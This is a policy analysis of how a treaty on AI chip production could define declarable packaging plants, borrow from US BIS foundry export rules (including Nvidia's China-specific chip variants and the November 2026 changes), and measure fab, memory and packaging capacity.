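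An accelerator on EMIB has no interposer to measure, so the annex would have to use the combined area of the dies instead. It should give that area in square millimeters because a "field" isn't a fixed unit in practice. TSMC equates 3.3 fields with about 2,700 mm², which makes one field about 820 mm². Packages are also growing quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages of 5.5 fields and plans 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028.

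**Connection pitch**, the distance between neighboring contacts, is a poor way to identify AI packaging because some consumer processors have a finer pitch than AI chips. The contacts under an H100 and its memory are roughly 40 to 55 microns apart, while those in AMD's stacked-cache gaming processors are 9 microns apart. A threshold of 10 microns would cover the plant that makes the AMD processors and exempt the one that makes the H100. A threshold of 60 microns would cover both, but also Intel's Meteor Lake laptop processors, at 36 microns. Neither threshold would cover Groq's chip, which is a single die.

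Any minimum total logic area that includes Google's fourth TPU would also include AMD's largest Genoa server processors. The TPU, which Google used to train large language models, has a die of less than 600 mm². The Genoa processors combine about 1,260 mm² of logic on an ordinary substrate, about 50% more than an H100 has.

**Package power.** Some of AMD's server processors draw 500 watts, while the same Google TPU draws less than 200. Power is also easy to change after packaging, because the owner can lower the limit in software and raise it later.

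### Combining the markers

Of the five criteria, HBM beside logic produces the fewest errors. Counting only packages with at least, say, 400 mm² of logic would exempt the Radeon VII, which has a 331 mm² die, but designers could avoid being counted by using smaller dies and making twice as many chips. A 390 mm² die on the H100's process would have a TPP of about 7,600, nearly as much as Huawei's Ascend 950.

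This marker also catches some ordinary products, but that does little harm because the threshold applies to plants, not individual products. A plant that attaches HBM to router chips has the equipment and memory supply to make AI chips, so it belongs on the list anyway.

A second marker, the area of logic connected in one unit, is more useful for AI chips that have no HBM. Some designers connect far more logic than any ordinary product contains. TrendForce's *Wafer-Level Packaging Showdown* (2025) names two, Cerebras and Tesla. Tesla's Dojo put 25 dies of 645 mm² on one fan-out wafer, or about 19 fields of logic, and the Cerebras processor covers about 54. Intel's largest Xeon 6 processors have less than three. A limit of 4,300 mm² of connected logic, about five fields, is well above the Xeons and well below Dojo.

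The rule would then require a plant to declare if it joins logic to HBM in one package, or if it makes or assembles units with more than 4,300 mm² of connected logic. HBM means any DRAM stack with a bandwidth density above 2 GB per second per mm², the US threshold. The annex must also exclude the base die inside an HBM stack from the definition of logic. Otherwise, every plant that stacks HBM4 on a logic base die would count as joining logic to HBM. This exception should end if manufacturers start putting AI arithmetic into the base die.

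The table applies the rule to three products. The die area for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, is an estimate because Nvidia doesn't publish it. Broadcom doesn't publish the area of its Tomahawk 5 switch chip either, but the chip is a single die, so it can't be larger than one field.

| | Nvidia B200 | AMD Ryzen 7 5800X3D | Broadcom Tomahawk 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Training and running AI models | Gaming PC | Data-center network switch |
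| Packaging | CoWoS-L | Cache joined by hybrid bonding, ordinary substrate | Ordinary substrate |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Logic area (mm²) | About 1,500 | About 206, plus 41 of stacked cache | At most 858 |
| Finest pitch between dies (microns) | Roughly 40 | 9 | No second die |
| Power (watts) | 1,000 | 105 | About 500 |
| Counts as 2.5D or 3D | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plant must declare | Yes | No | No |

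Of the two ordinary products, the switch chip is harder to tell apart from AI chips. It is about as big as an H100 die and draws more power than many accelerators, so a rule based on area or power would probably catch it. One version of its successor, Tomahawk 6, has optical connections in the same package, which TSMC builds by stacking dies, so a "2.5D or 3D" rule would start to catch switches. The HBM rule would keep both versions off the list.

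### AI chips without an interposer

The rule doesn't mention interposers, which matters more each year. EMIB and the OSATs' fan-out methods already connect HBM without a full silicon interposer. ASE, the largest OSAT, offers a fan-out method with up to 12 layers of wiring, and its subsidiary SPIL embeds silicon bridges in the wiring.

HBM may soon not need 2.5D packaging. In December 2025, the standards body JEDEC announced that it was close to finishing SPHBM4, a type of HBM with a quarter of the usual data connections, each running four times as fast. With fewer connections, the stack could sit on an ordinary substrate. An annex that used 2.5D packaging as its trigger would miss a plant that mounted SPHBM4 on ordinary substrates, but a rule based on HBM beside logic would still cover it.

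The packaging rule would still not cover Groq's chip, which has to be identified at the logic fab. Many ordinary chips use the same kind of package, so any marker broad enough to include Groq's would also include thousands of other products.

### Who packages AI chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that an agreement could track new chips, or halt production altogether, partly because TSMC dominates packaging, with "no current alternative at comparable scale or yield". That was a fair description of 2025, when DIGITIMES estimated that only about 8% of high-end cloud accelerators used "CoWoS-like" packaging, but it is becoming less accurate.

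CoWoS has two main steps. In chip-on-wafer, the plant attaches the dies to the interposer, and in wafer-on-substrate it attaches the interposer to the substrate. TSMC has long outsourced much of the second step to OSATs. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) relays Korean and Taiwanese press reports that TSMC will now outsource much more of the first step too. Under another plan, chip designers would ship finished wafers from TSMC straight to ASE or SPIL, and TSMC would have no part in the packaging.

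A declaration rule must specify which of these plants it covers. The plant that first puts the logic and the HBM into one assembly should have the full duty to declare. A plant that only mounts finished assemblies on substrates could report how many it received and shipped, so that inspectors can compare its numbers with the first plant's. Fabs that make bare interposers could stay exempt, because these contain neither computing circuits nor memory. GlobalFoundries, for example, has agreed to supply interposers to TSMC from 2028.

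TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so every figure comes from brokers, suppliers or the press. UDN's *ASIC、CPU推動CoWoS產能擴張 瑞銀按讚11台廠* reports UBS's estimate, and UDN's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* reports one from unnamed analysts. Others appear in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. All these estimates are in wafers per month.

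| Who made the estimate | Reported by | 2026 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UBS | UDN | 160,000 worldwide at year-end, of which ASE 20,000 | 270,000 worldwide at the end of 2027 |
| Investors quoted by Economic Daily News | TrendForce | TSMC 120,000–140,000, OSATs 50,000–60,000 | – |
| Mydrivers, a Chinese news site | TrendForce | TSMC 130,000–140,000 at year-end | – |
| China Times | Asianet Newsable | TSMC over 130,000 | TSMC 200,000 in 2027 |
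| Unnamed industry sources | Tom's Hardware | TSMC over 106,000 | TSMC 227,000 in 2027 |
| Unnamed analysts | UDN | TSMC 130,000 at year-end | TSMC 260,000 and others 110,000 at the end of 2028 |

The estimates for TSMC differ less than they appear to. If its capacity grew steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 135,000 over the year, the average would be about 102,000, so the figure of 106,000 may be an average and the others year-end values. The OSAT figures differ more. UBS's world total implies about 30,000 wafers a month outside TSMC, roughly half of what the investors expect. UBS's figure for ASE covers only chip-on-wafer, and the investors may also have counted lines that do only the on-substrate step. An annex that counted "CoWoS capacity" without naming the step would be ambiguous in the same way.

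UBS's forecast for the end of 2027 gives TSMC 180,000 wafers a month, ASE 70,000 and Amkor 20,000. These add up to exactly 270,000, which leaves nothing for plants in China. Yet Chinese plants almost certainly package most of Huawei's Ascend chips, about 1.5 million in 2026. If about 25 fit on a wafer, as they would with interposers the size of the H100's, that takes about 5,000 wafers a month. This is a small share of the world total, but an inspectorate would particularly want to see those plants.

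By UBS's figures, a third of the capacity would be outside TSMC within about a year. Full packaging by OSATs is still a young business, from which ASE expects $300 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion in 2027, Mukherjee reports in *ASX's LEAP Demand Accelerates*. There are still few enough companies to monitor, but Koopmanschap and Barten's argument now depends on several companies cooperating instead of one.

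### How fast a line could switch

How quickly a packaging line can switch to AI chips depends on what it makes now. Server processors already compete with GPUs for CoWoS capacity, according to Tom's Hardware, and UBS counts them among the main reasons for the next round of expansion. To switch a line from server processors to AI chips, the owner needs interposers of a different design, a supply of HBM and a tested recipe, but few new machines. Nobody has published a measured time for the switch. A few months seems plausible for a new product, and less for one the plant has packaged before. Epoch AI's figure of eight weeks from packaging to shipment would be added to that.

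Phone chip packaging is becoming more like AI packaging. DIGITIMES reports that Apple's A20 processor uses a new packaging method that adds to demand for chip-on-wafer capacity. The method places memory beside the processor while both are still on a wafer, so it differs from AI packaging mainly in that the memory is far too slow to count as HBM. A rule based only on "memory beside logic" would therefore also cover iPhone packaging.

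A plant without chip-on-wafer equipment would take much longer. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts the wait for new tools at seven to nine months or more, followed by installation and trial runs. The plant would also need more testers, since a Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper chip. A company with money and the right suppliers can still expand quickly. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 35,000 and 40,000 at the end of 2024.

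These delays suggest the same arrangement as for logic and DRAM. A plant would declare once it joins HBM to logic, and a plant without HBM work would give notice before ordering chip-on-wafer bonding tools or accepting its first HBM stacks. Notice of a tool order would usually give inspectors more than half a year's warning. Notice of HBM deliveries would give much less, perhaps only a few weeks, but it would cover server processor lines that already have the tools, and inspectors could check it against the memory makers' shipping records.

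Neither delay protects against a small secret project. The 325 H100s in the earlier example of a hidden training run would need about 13 interposer wafers, which a pilot line could package with spare capacity. For a project of that size, HBM stacks and logic dies missing from other plants' accounts are better evidence than anything at the packaging plant.

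## Testing the chip or testing the plant

At a packaging plant that joins HBM to logic chips, testing what the plant makes gives nearly the same result as testing what it could make, but at a logic fab the two tests fail in different ways.

A product test keeps most production out of the system, but someone has to identify which designs are AI chips, and only the designer is sure to know. A capability test can be applied without information from the designer, but it also covers every phone and PC chip made on the same lines. Mistakes in a product test leave AI chips undeclared, while those in a capability test mostly create unnecessary paperwork.

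US export rules began by testing the chip and have moved toward testing the plant. In 2022 BIS set limits on a chip's performance. Since January 2025 it has presumed that any logic chip from an advanced process is an AI chip until someone shows otherwise, and in November 2026 it made that presumption harder to rebut. Each change came after companies had found ways, sometimes legal, around the previous version.

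### The chip test

BIS judges a chip by its TPP and, since October 2023, by its performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The H100's performance density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or 19.4. The Bureau of Industry and Security sorts chips into two classes, and a chip belongs to a class if it meets the criteria in either of that class's rows.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
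| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

BIS created the lower class to learn about exports of chips just under the main limits. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls it a "gray zone" in which exporters must notify the government before exporting. Chips that aren't meant for data centers, such as gaming cards, are exempt from both classes if their TPP is below 4,800.

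Without a performance density threshold, a designer could avoid the TPP limit by selling the same computing power in smaller chips. If an H100 were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, under the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 19.4, which would put it in the upper class. The designer would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces of about 81 mm² to get each one below the TPP floor of 1,600, and each piece would need its own package and memory.

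A designer can also lower the density by spreading the same circuits over more silicon. BIS counts only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors, so the extra area has to come from advanced wafers rather than cheap dies from an old fab. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 must keep its density below 3.2 to stay out of both classes, so it needs at least 750 mm² of advanced logic, close to the largest die that a scanner can print.

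### Chips that Nvidia designed to fit

The first version of the test, from October 2022, had no density limit. A chip needed a license for China if its total processing performance (TPP) reached 4,800 and its links to other chips reached 600 GB per second. Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB per second. Nvidia kept the TPP the same, slowed the links to 400 GB per second and sold the chip in China as the A800. It then did the same with the H100, which became the H800.

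Slower links hurt training but did not prevent it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s. BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability, and in October 2023 it replaced the link-speed limit with one on performance density. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fast links but much less computing power. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds and assumes, as is generally believed, that the H20 has the same 814 mm² die as the H100.

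| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | License for China, 2022 limits | License for China, 2023 limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 at which it would have entered the lower class. The RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of roughly 5,300, was over the limit for consumer chips, so Nvidia also made a version of it for China, the 4090 D, with about 4,700.

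The H20 can outperform the H100 at some tasks, although it has only 15% of the H100's TPP. It has 96 GB of HBM, which it reads at 4 TB per second, faster than the H100. In the earlier example of one person using a model with 70 billion weights, the H20 could produce about 57 word fragments per second, compared with 48 for the H100. In April 2025 the US government required a license for the H20 after all, in a letter to Nvidia that also covered other chips with the same memory or link speed. The government began granting licenses a few months later.

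For a treaty, it matters more that these differences hardly exist at the fab. Nvidia made the H100 and H800 from the same die. If the H20 also uses it, TSMC would start identical wafers for all three, and Nvidia would decide later which circuits to disable. Depending on that decision, a wafer with 63 such dies would yield 63 H100-equivalents or about 9, which is close to what a 12 nm wafer of V100s provides. A state could truthfully report that a line makes only H20-class chips, then stop disabling the circuits without changing the wafer count.

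### What a foundry can tell from a design

A designer sends the foundry a layout file, usually in GDS format, which contains the shapes to print on each layer. The foundry also knows the process, the die size and the number of wafers ordered. It can estimate the number of transistors from this information, using either of two methods BIS allows.

The quick method multiplies the die area by the highest transistor density of the process. For the A100, 826 mm² at 91 million transistors per mm² gives about 75 billion, while the true count is 54.2 billion. The overestimate is acceptable because a die whose highest possible count is under a limit must be under it. Any die smaller than 330 mm² at TSMC's 7 nm density, or about 217 mm² at 5 nm, has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For dies near the limit, the foundry can estimate the count by running standard design-checking software on the layout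 file.

Speed is much harder to work out. BIS acknowledges that judging a chip's performance from its design file is difficult and that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the file. If another company packages the chip, the foundry doesn't know how many dies will share a package or whether HBM will sit beside them. It also may not know who the customer is working for.

TSMC's experience with Huawei involved most of these problems. TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, and in October 2024 TSMC told the US Commerce Department that one of its chips was inside. According to Reuters' *U.S. Ordered TSMC to Halt Shipments to China of Chips* (2024), TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because Sophgo's chip matched the one in Huawei's processor. Reuters couldn't establish how the chip got there. Within weeks of TSMC's disclosure, the Commerce Department ordered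 it to stop making AI chips and GPUs at 7 nm or below for Chinese customers.

BIS's guidance at the time advised foundries to be suspicious of a product with both more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A 665 mm² die, the size used in the Ascend 910C, could have about 60 billion transistors at TSMC's 7 nm density, so a foundry could have checked the transistor criterion from the die's area alone. But the packager adds the HBM later, so a foundry that ships bare dies has to rely on the customer to say whether the product will include it.

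### The presumption of January 2025

BIS's foundry rule starts from the plant and covers any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or an OSAT wants to ship such a chip, BIS presumes that the chip belongs to the upper class and is meant for data centers. The company then needs a license unless it overcomes the presumption in one of the three ways the rule provides.

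- An approved or authorized designer provides a datasheet or other statement showing that TPP and performance density are under the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and states that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An OSAT on an approved list packages the chip and makes the same statement.

The transistor count is the total for all the advanced logic dies in a package, so splitting a chip into several dies doesn't lower the count if they are packaged together. For chips without HBM, the limit is due to rise in later years.

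The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla, and the list of approved OSATs had 24. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't join either list, and new applicants must accept on-site reviews by US officials. Designers based in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the US could get "authorized" status more easily. They could have it without vetting until April 2026, and since then only for 180 days after applying for approval. In return, the foundry must report to BIS every quarter the names of each authorized designer's chips in the upper class and the number sold. It must also fill in a questionnaire about the customer, covering warning signs such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be overpaying.

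The rule therefore combines both approaches. It presumes that a chip is restricted because of the plant's process, but evidence about the chip itself can clear it. The presumption doesn't depend on the customer's claims, and the evidence has to come from a company that BIS trusts. BIS expected only 375 more license applications a year, since the designers that account for most foundry revenue could use one of the three ways to clear their chips.

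The transistor limit is the weak part. The H100 has a TPP of about 198 per billion transistors. With the same ratio and transistor density, a chip with just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, well over the 4,800 threshold, on a die of roughly 305 mm². It could also have HBM, because a count below 30 billion is enough to pass on its own. Three of these chips would have a higher total TPP than an H100. Selling them without a license would still be illegal, but a foundry with a correct transistor count would have no reason to look further.

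Groq's first processor falls in this gap. By Groq's published figures, it has about 27 billion transistors and performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 6,000. It has no HBM. A transistor count would therefore clear it, and only the designer's datasheet would show that it belongs to the upper class.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) asked BIS to exempt more chips by dropping the presumption for those with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that nobody is likely to train AI on them. But at the H100's efficiency, 10 billion transistors would give a TPP of almost 2,000 and a density of 19.4, which is enough for the upper class. The association also offered a much safer fallback, which would not exempt chips with HBM or an equivalent, such as direct connections between dies.

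Its other objections are practical, and negotiators would hear them again:

- **Prototypes.** Several designers often share one wafer, called a multi-project wafer, to try out designs cheaply. The association wanted an exemption, if necessary with a ceiling of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each customer. If the dies were the size of an H100, 600 of them would be nearly twice what the hidden training run in the earlier example needs. Prototype dies are usually much smaller, so a ceiling on total die area would deal with this.
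- **Dummy transistors.** Designers add transistors that do nothing, so that etching and polishing work evenly across the die. The rule doesn't settle whether they count.
- **Timing.** The foundry needs the OSAT's statement before it ships the wafers, when the finished package doesn't exist yet. The OSAT can only vouch for a plan.

### What the November 2026 rule closed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule on remote access to data centers that took effect on November 19, 2026, also changed the foundry rule. It kept the presumption but closed two of the three ways around it for certain designers.

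Neither a foundry that packages a chip itself nor an approved OSAT can still clear the chip by stating its transistor count if the designer is located in one of the listed countries or has an ultimate parent headquartered in one. According to the National Law Review, these are the countries in three US groups of concern (D:1, D:4 and D:5), all of which include China, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Either condition is enough, so a Singapore office of a company from elsewhere is also affected.

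| Who vouches for the chip | What they state | Designer or parent in a listed country | All other designers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved or authorized designer | TPP and performance density | Open if the designer qualifies | Open |
| Foundry that packages the chip | Transistor count | Closed | Open |
| Approved OSAT | Transistor count | Closed | Open |

Chinese designers can't get onto the approved list, so their chips need a license, even those obviously meant for phones. The rule also requires a license, whatever the destination, for any upper-class chip by a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight points out that this affects Israeli designers, who must obtain full approval because Israel isn't in the country groups that would let them become authorized.

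BIS says its reason is oversight of companies that use advanced fabs in third countries. The Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이, 2026) describes the aim more specifically, as stopping Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting AI chips into designs below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean and Taiwanese foundries, which is the gap described above. Instead of lowering the limit or excluding chips with HBM, BIS chose to stop accepting the transistor count from designers in those countries.

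Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* wrongly presents the presumption as new, although it dates from January 2025. It also says that even a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM can't escape suspicion. BIS's own drafting may have caused some of the confusion. One paragraph of the 2025 rule told foundries to presume that chips *below* 30 billion transistors were AI chips, while BIS's explanation of the same rule said *exceeding*. A similar error in a treaty annex would give a state an excuse for not complying.

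### The effect on phones and televisions

Phones, televisions and cars use chips at 16 nm and below, so closing the two ways affected many products that have nothing to do with AI. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had held several shipments while it checked customers against the new rule, and that some of those customers were designers outside China. Tom's Hardware relayed the report and cited a source who said the hold covered smartphone processors and self-driving chips and would hurt startups across Asia. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed this and that nobody had said how many shipments were held.

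Two other reports also describe holds on Chinese orders. The Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers, including consumer electronics makers, that deliveries would stop while the foundries applied for licenses. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, which summarizes that report, cites an industry insider who expects the government to approve phone chips but thinks the process could cause long delays. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, cites two people who say TSMC halted affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a license. All three reports rest on unnamed sources. TSMC said only that it would comply with the rules and that it doesn't comment on market rumors. The holds on Chinese orders are well supported, but the claim about designers elsewhere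 comes only from Nikkei Asia.

Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes at 3 nm, is an example. Xiaomi gives the chip's transistor count as 19 billion. Until November, TSMC or an approved OSAT could clear such a chip by stating the count. Now it needs a license, although nobody doubts that it is for phones.

The two people who spoke to Reuters also said that TSMC's new guidance generally lets Chinese designers use 28 nm and 40 nm processes if their chips have no HBM and don't need advanced packaging. The guidance thus combines tests of the process, memory and packaging, much as an annex might. It would still allow AI chips that keep all their data in SRAM.

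### What a treaty could borrow

The presumption is worth copying in a treaty, where it would do far less damage than in export law. A wrong presumption about a phone processor stops a delivery under the US rule, but under a declaration duty it would only add a line to a report. A treaty could therefore presume that every wafer from a fab below the pitch limit carries AI dies until the fab documents the design, and apply this to all countries without blocking shipments. Wrong presumptions would become a serious problem only if the agreement also capped production, because each wrongly counted wafer would then use up part of a state's allowance.

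BIS was also right to begin with facts that are easy to check. A fab could report the process, die area, wafer count and packaging plant for each design, and open the layout file only for designs near a limit. Inspectors with one sample die could measure its area and pitches and repeat the quick estimate without seeing the file. If contracts forbid foundries from analyzing customers' files, a state that joins the agreement can change its law to allow it.

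A limit of 30 billion transistors with HBM allowed is too generous, and no transistor count separates a phone processor from a small AI chip. The rule could instead require the fab to explain any design that will sit beside HBM, whatever its size, and any other die larger than about 300 mm². Phone processors, at 110 to 140 mm², would need no explanation, but Groq's 725 mm² chip and some large PC and network chips would. Huawei's move to smaller dies shows that die size is a poor way to define an AI chip, but here it would only determine which designs need explaining.

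Packagers are a useful second source because they know what is in the finished package. A treaty can also avoid the timing problem that the Semiconductor Industry Association raised, because no shipment would have to wait for the packager's statement. The packager could report after assembly, and inspectors could then compare its numbers with the fab's.

The lists of trusted companies wouldn't work in an international agreement. BIS decides whom to believe largely by where a company has its headquarters, which works when one government writes the rules. If the United States and China were both parties, each would want to list its own designers and exclude the other's. Designers' statements could still save inspectors time, but they would need the same spot checks for every country, such as testing a few finished chips against their datasheets.

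The bigger difference is who has the motive to cheat. The US rule applies when a company exports, reexports or transfers a chip, and it works because TSMC would lose much more from a violation than from turning away a customer. A state-owned fab that supplies a government data center in the same country doesn't have that incentive to comply. The duty should therefore begin when a wafer enters production rather than when a chip is exported or transferred, and the state should be responsible for false reports by its fabs.

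Foundries would object to revealing their customers' orders. But under the 2025 rule TSMC, a Taiwanese company, already has to send the US government quarterly reports on some of its customers, with product names and quantities. That is close to what a treaty would require of a logic fab. However, the foundries accepted this from a government that could block their access to American chipmaking tools, and they might not accept it as easily from an inspectorate with staff from their competitors' countries.

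## Units for stating production capacity

Declaration rules need to specify what fab owners should count. The MIRI draft caps "total annual production of AI chips" without specifying whether that means the number of chips or their computing power. Nvidia's H100 has one large logic die and the B200 has two, so a country that switched from the H100 to the B200 could make the same number of chips and more than double the computing power it produced.

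H100-equivalents would work as a unit for finished chips. But logic fabs, memory plants and packaging plants each handle only part of a chip's production, so their capacity needs separate units, and someone has to convert those units into computing power.

### Three meanings of capacity

Suppose a company builds a fab with room for 30,000 wafers a month, has installed tools for 12,000, and started 9,000 last month. The company could truthfully report any of these numbers as the fab's capacity. A threshold of 10,000 wafers a month would cover the fab if the annex defined capacity as designed or installed capacity, but not if it defined capacity as actual output.

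Output usually stays close to installed capacity when demand is strong. Chipmakers worldwide used 91.2% of their capacity in the second quarter of 2006, according to SICAS, an industry statistics program (Semiconductor Digest, 2006). But companies don't all define capacity the same way. In *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising*, Jewell (2014) divided the wafer shipments of TSMC and UMC, the two largest foundries at the time, by their stated capacity and got more than 100% in some quarters. He attributed this to differences in definition and timing. He also wrote that reliable worldwide capacity figures ended when SICAS disbanded in 2011.

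The Chemical Weapons Convention defines production capacity as a plant's "annual quantitative potential for manufacturing a specific chemical", based on the process in use or, if the plant isn't running yet, the planned process. States declare the nameplate capacity, which is the output in conditions optimized for quantity, as shown in one or more test runs. If there is no such figure, they declare the design capacity, which engineers calculate.

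Under the convention, a demonstrated maximum takes precedence over a calculated one, and current output doesn't count. This approach also suits an agreement on chips, because a country preparing for breakout could hide spare capacity from an output report by running its fabs slowly. A fab can't easily stage a test run, since a wafer takes months to finish, but its records show its best month. The annex could define installed capacity as output in the best month of the past two years, plus a calculated amount for any tools added since. A new fab's capacity would have to be calculated.

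The words "a specific chemical" are harder to copy, because the owner of a fab that has made only phone processors could argue that its capacity for AI dies is zero. The annex should define capacity by manufacturing process, regardless of which designs the fab makes with it.

### The candidate units

| Unit | Who can measure it | What it exposes | How to game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wafer starts per month | Logic or DRAM fab | How busy the fab is, expansion plans | Label production wafers as test wafers |
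| Good dies | Whoever tests the wafers | Yield, if wafer starts are known | Fail usable dies and package them later |
| HBM stacks | Stacking plant | Stacking yield, size of customers' orders | Make fewer, taller stacks |
| HBM bits | Stacking plant | The same | Make faster stacks with less capacity |
| Interposer wafers | Packaging plant | Capacity promised to each customer | Switch to silicon bridges or panels |
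| Finished packages | Final test floor | Sales before the company announces them | Put more silicon in each package |
| Total TPP or H100-equivalents | Designer, or a laboratory with a sample | Speed of unreleased products | Disable circuits and restore them later |

Wafer starts are the easiest of these units for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. For 3 nm in the last quarter of 2025, this gives about 400,000 wafers ($8.01 billion ÷ $20,000), compared with SemiAnalysis's independent estimate of 385,000. The method works only for a company that publishes its revenue by process, so it would be of little use for a state-owned fab.

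The annex would also have to fix the wafer's diameter. SICAS converted all capacity to 200 mm wafers. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so 10,000 of them count as 22,500 of the 200 mm wafers. A wafer count also needs a description of the process. For example, a company looking for a second source for a power-management chip can't use another foundry's 40 nm capacity if that foundry has tuned its process for radio chips. The OECD found that the two main commercial datasets don't break capacity down by process technology.

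Whether memory capacity is stated in stacks or bits matters because stacks are getting taller. A plant that switches from eight-die to twelve-die HBM3E, using the same DRAM dies, makes a third fewer stacks but the same number of bits. An AI chip needs a certain number of stacks to get its bandwidth, so the bit count alone could overstate how many chips the memory would supply. Reporting the number of stacks of each height would show both the total bits and how many chips the memory could supply.

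### Why yield is the most sensitive number

The cost of making a good chip depends on yield. Epoch AI estimates that yields for AI logic dies at advanced nodes are 50–85% and that a 5 nm wafer costs about $17,500. With 63 large dies on a wafer, each good die costs about $330 at 85% yield and $560 at 50%. A customer who knew the yield could judge how low a price to ask for, and a competitor could judge how its own yield compared.

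Anyone who knows both the number of wafer starts and the number of good dies can calculate the yield, because the size of the die determines how many fit on a wafer. Neither number is enough on its own. An inspectorate therefore can't check one against the other without learning the yield.

Chipmakers have already objected to disclosing production data. In 2023 the US Commerce Department asked companies applying for chip subsidies for their wafer numbers, operating rates, output, yields and expected prices, according to the Korean business news site KED Global. Tom's Hardware's *Korean Chipmakers Say CHIPS Act Requirements Unacceptable* relays a report that Korean companies saw this as a threat to their trade secrets. NIST, the agency that ran the program, responded to concerns like these by citing legal protections against public release, which cover everything an applicant submits from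 its first statement of interest onward. Samsung and SK hynix both eventually accepted awards, but a treaty wouldn't offer companies money in return for disclosure.

### A unit that doesn't depend on the product

Uranium enrichment has a unit that describes a plant whatever it makes. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium, of which about 0.71% is the isotope uranium-235, into a richer stream called the product and a poorer one called the tails. Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) defines the SWU as the standard measure of the effort this takes. For P kilograms of product, T of tails and F of feed, with uranium-235 fractions p, t and f:

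SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Making one kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 5%, with tails at 0.25%, takes 10.3 kg of feed and leaves 9.3 kg of tails. The formula gives 2.65 + 9.3 × 5.96 − 10.3 × 4.87, or 7.9 SWU, which matches the figure in the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. At the same tails level, a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium at 90% takes about 208 SWU. A plant has the same capacity in SWU per year whichever product it makes, but the number of kilograms it can produce per year differs.

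SWU also allows a fair comparison between machines. According to the World Nuclear Association, a European centrifuge does 40 to 100 SWU a year and the very large American model about 350, so a count of centrifuges could misstate capacity by a factor of almost nine. Electricity use would be an even worse measure, because the older diffusion process used about 50 times as much per SWU as centrifuges do. SWU also works for every meaning of capacity. The Australian Parliament's *World enrichment plants* lists nameplate capacity and annual production in separate columns, both in SWU, and Nuclear News' *Urenco to add 2.1 million SWU of enrichment capacity* (2026) uses the same unit for a plant in New Mexico that Urenco hasn't built yet.

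Wafer starts are a fab's closest equivalent to SWU, but some wafers take much more work than others. When the 28 nm line in the earlier example converted to a 7 nm-class process, its output fell from 40,000 wafers a month to 10,000, but the same scanners still made 400,000 immersion exposures a month. Exposures per month would therefore describe the line whatever it makes, and inspectors could take the number from the scanners' logs. The unit is cruder than SWU because it leaves out etching and deposition, and because one EUV exposure can replace several DUV ones. Still, inspectors could use it alongside wafer starts to work out how many advanced wafers an older line's scanners could handle.

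### The smallest of three flows

An AI chip needs logic, memory and packaging, and a shortage of any one of them limits how many chips come out. Output is therefore:

Finished packages = packaging yield × the smallest of these three flows:

- good logic dies ÷ logic dies per package
- good HBM stacks ÷ HBM stacks per package
- interposer wafers × packages per wafer

H100-equivalents = finished packages × TPP per package ÷ 15,824

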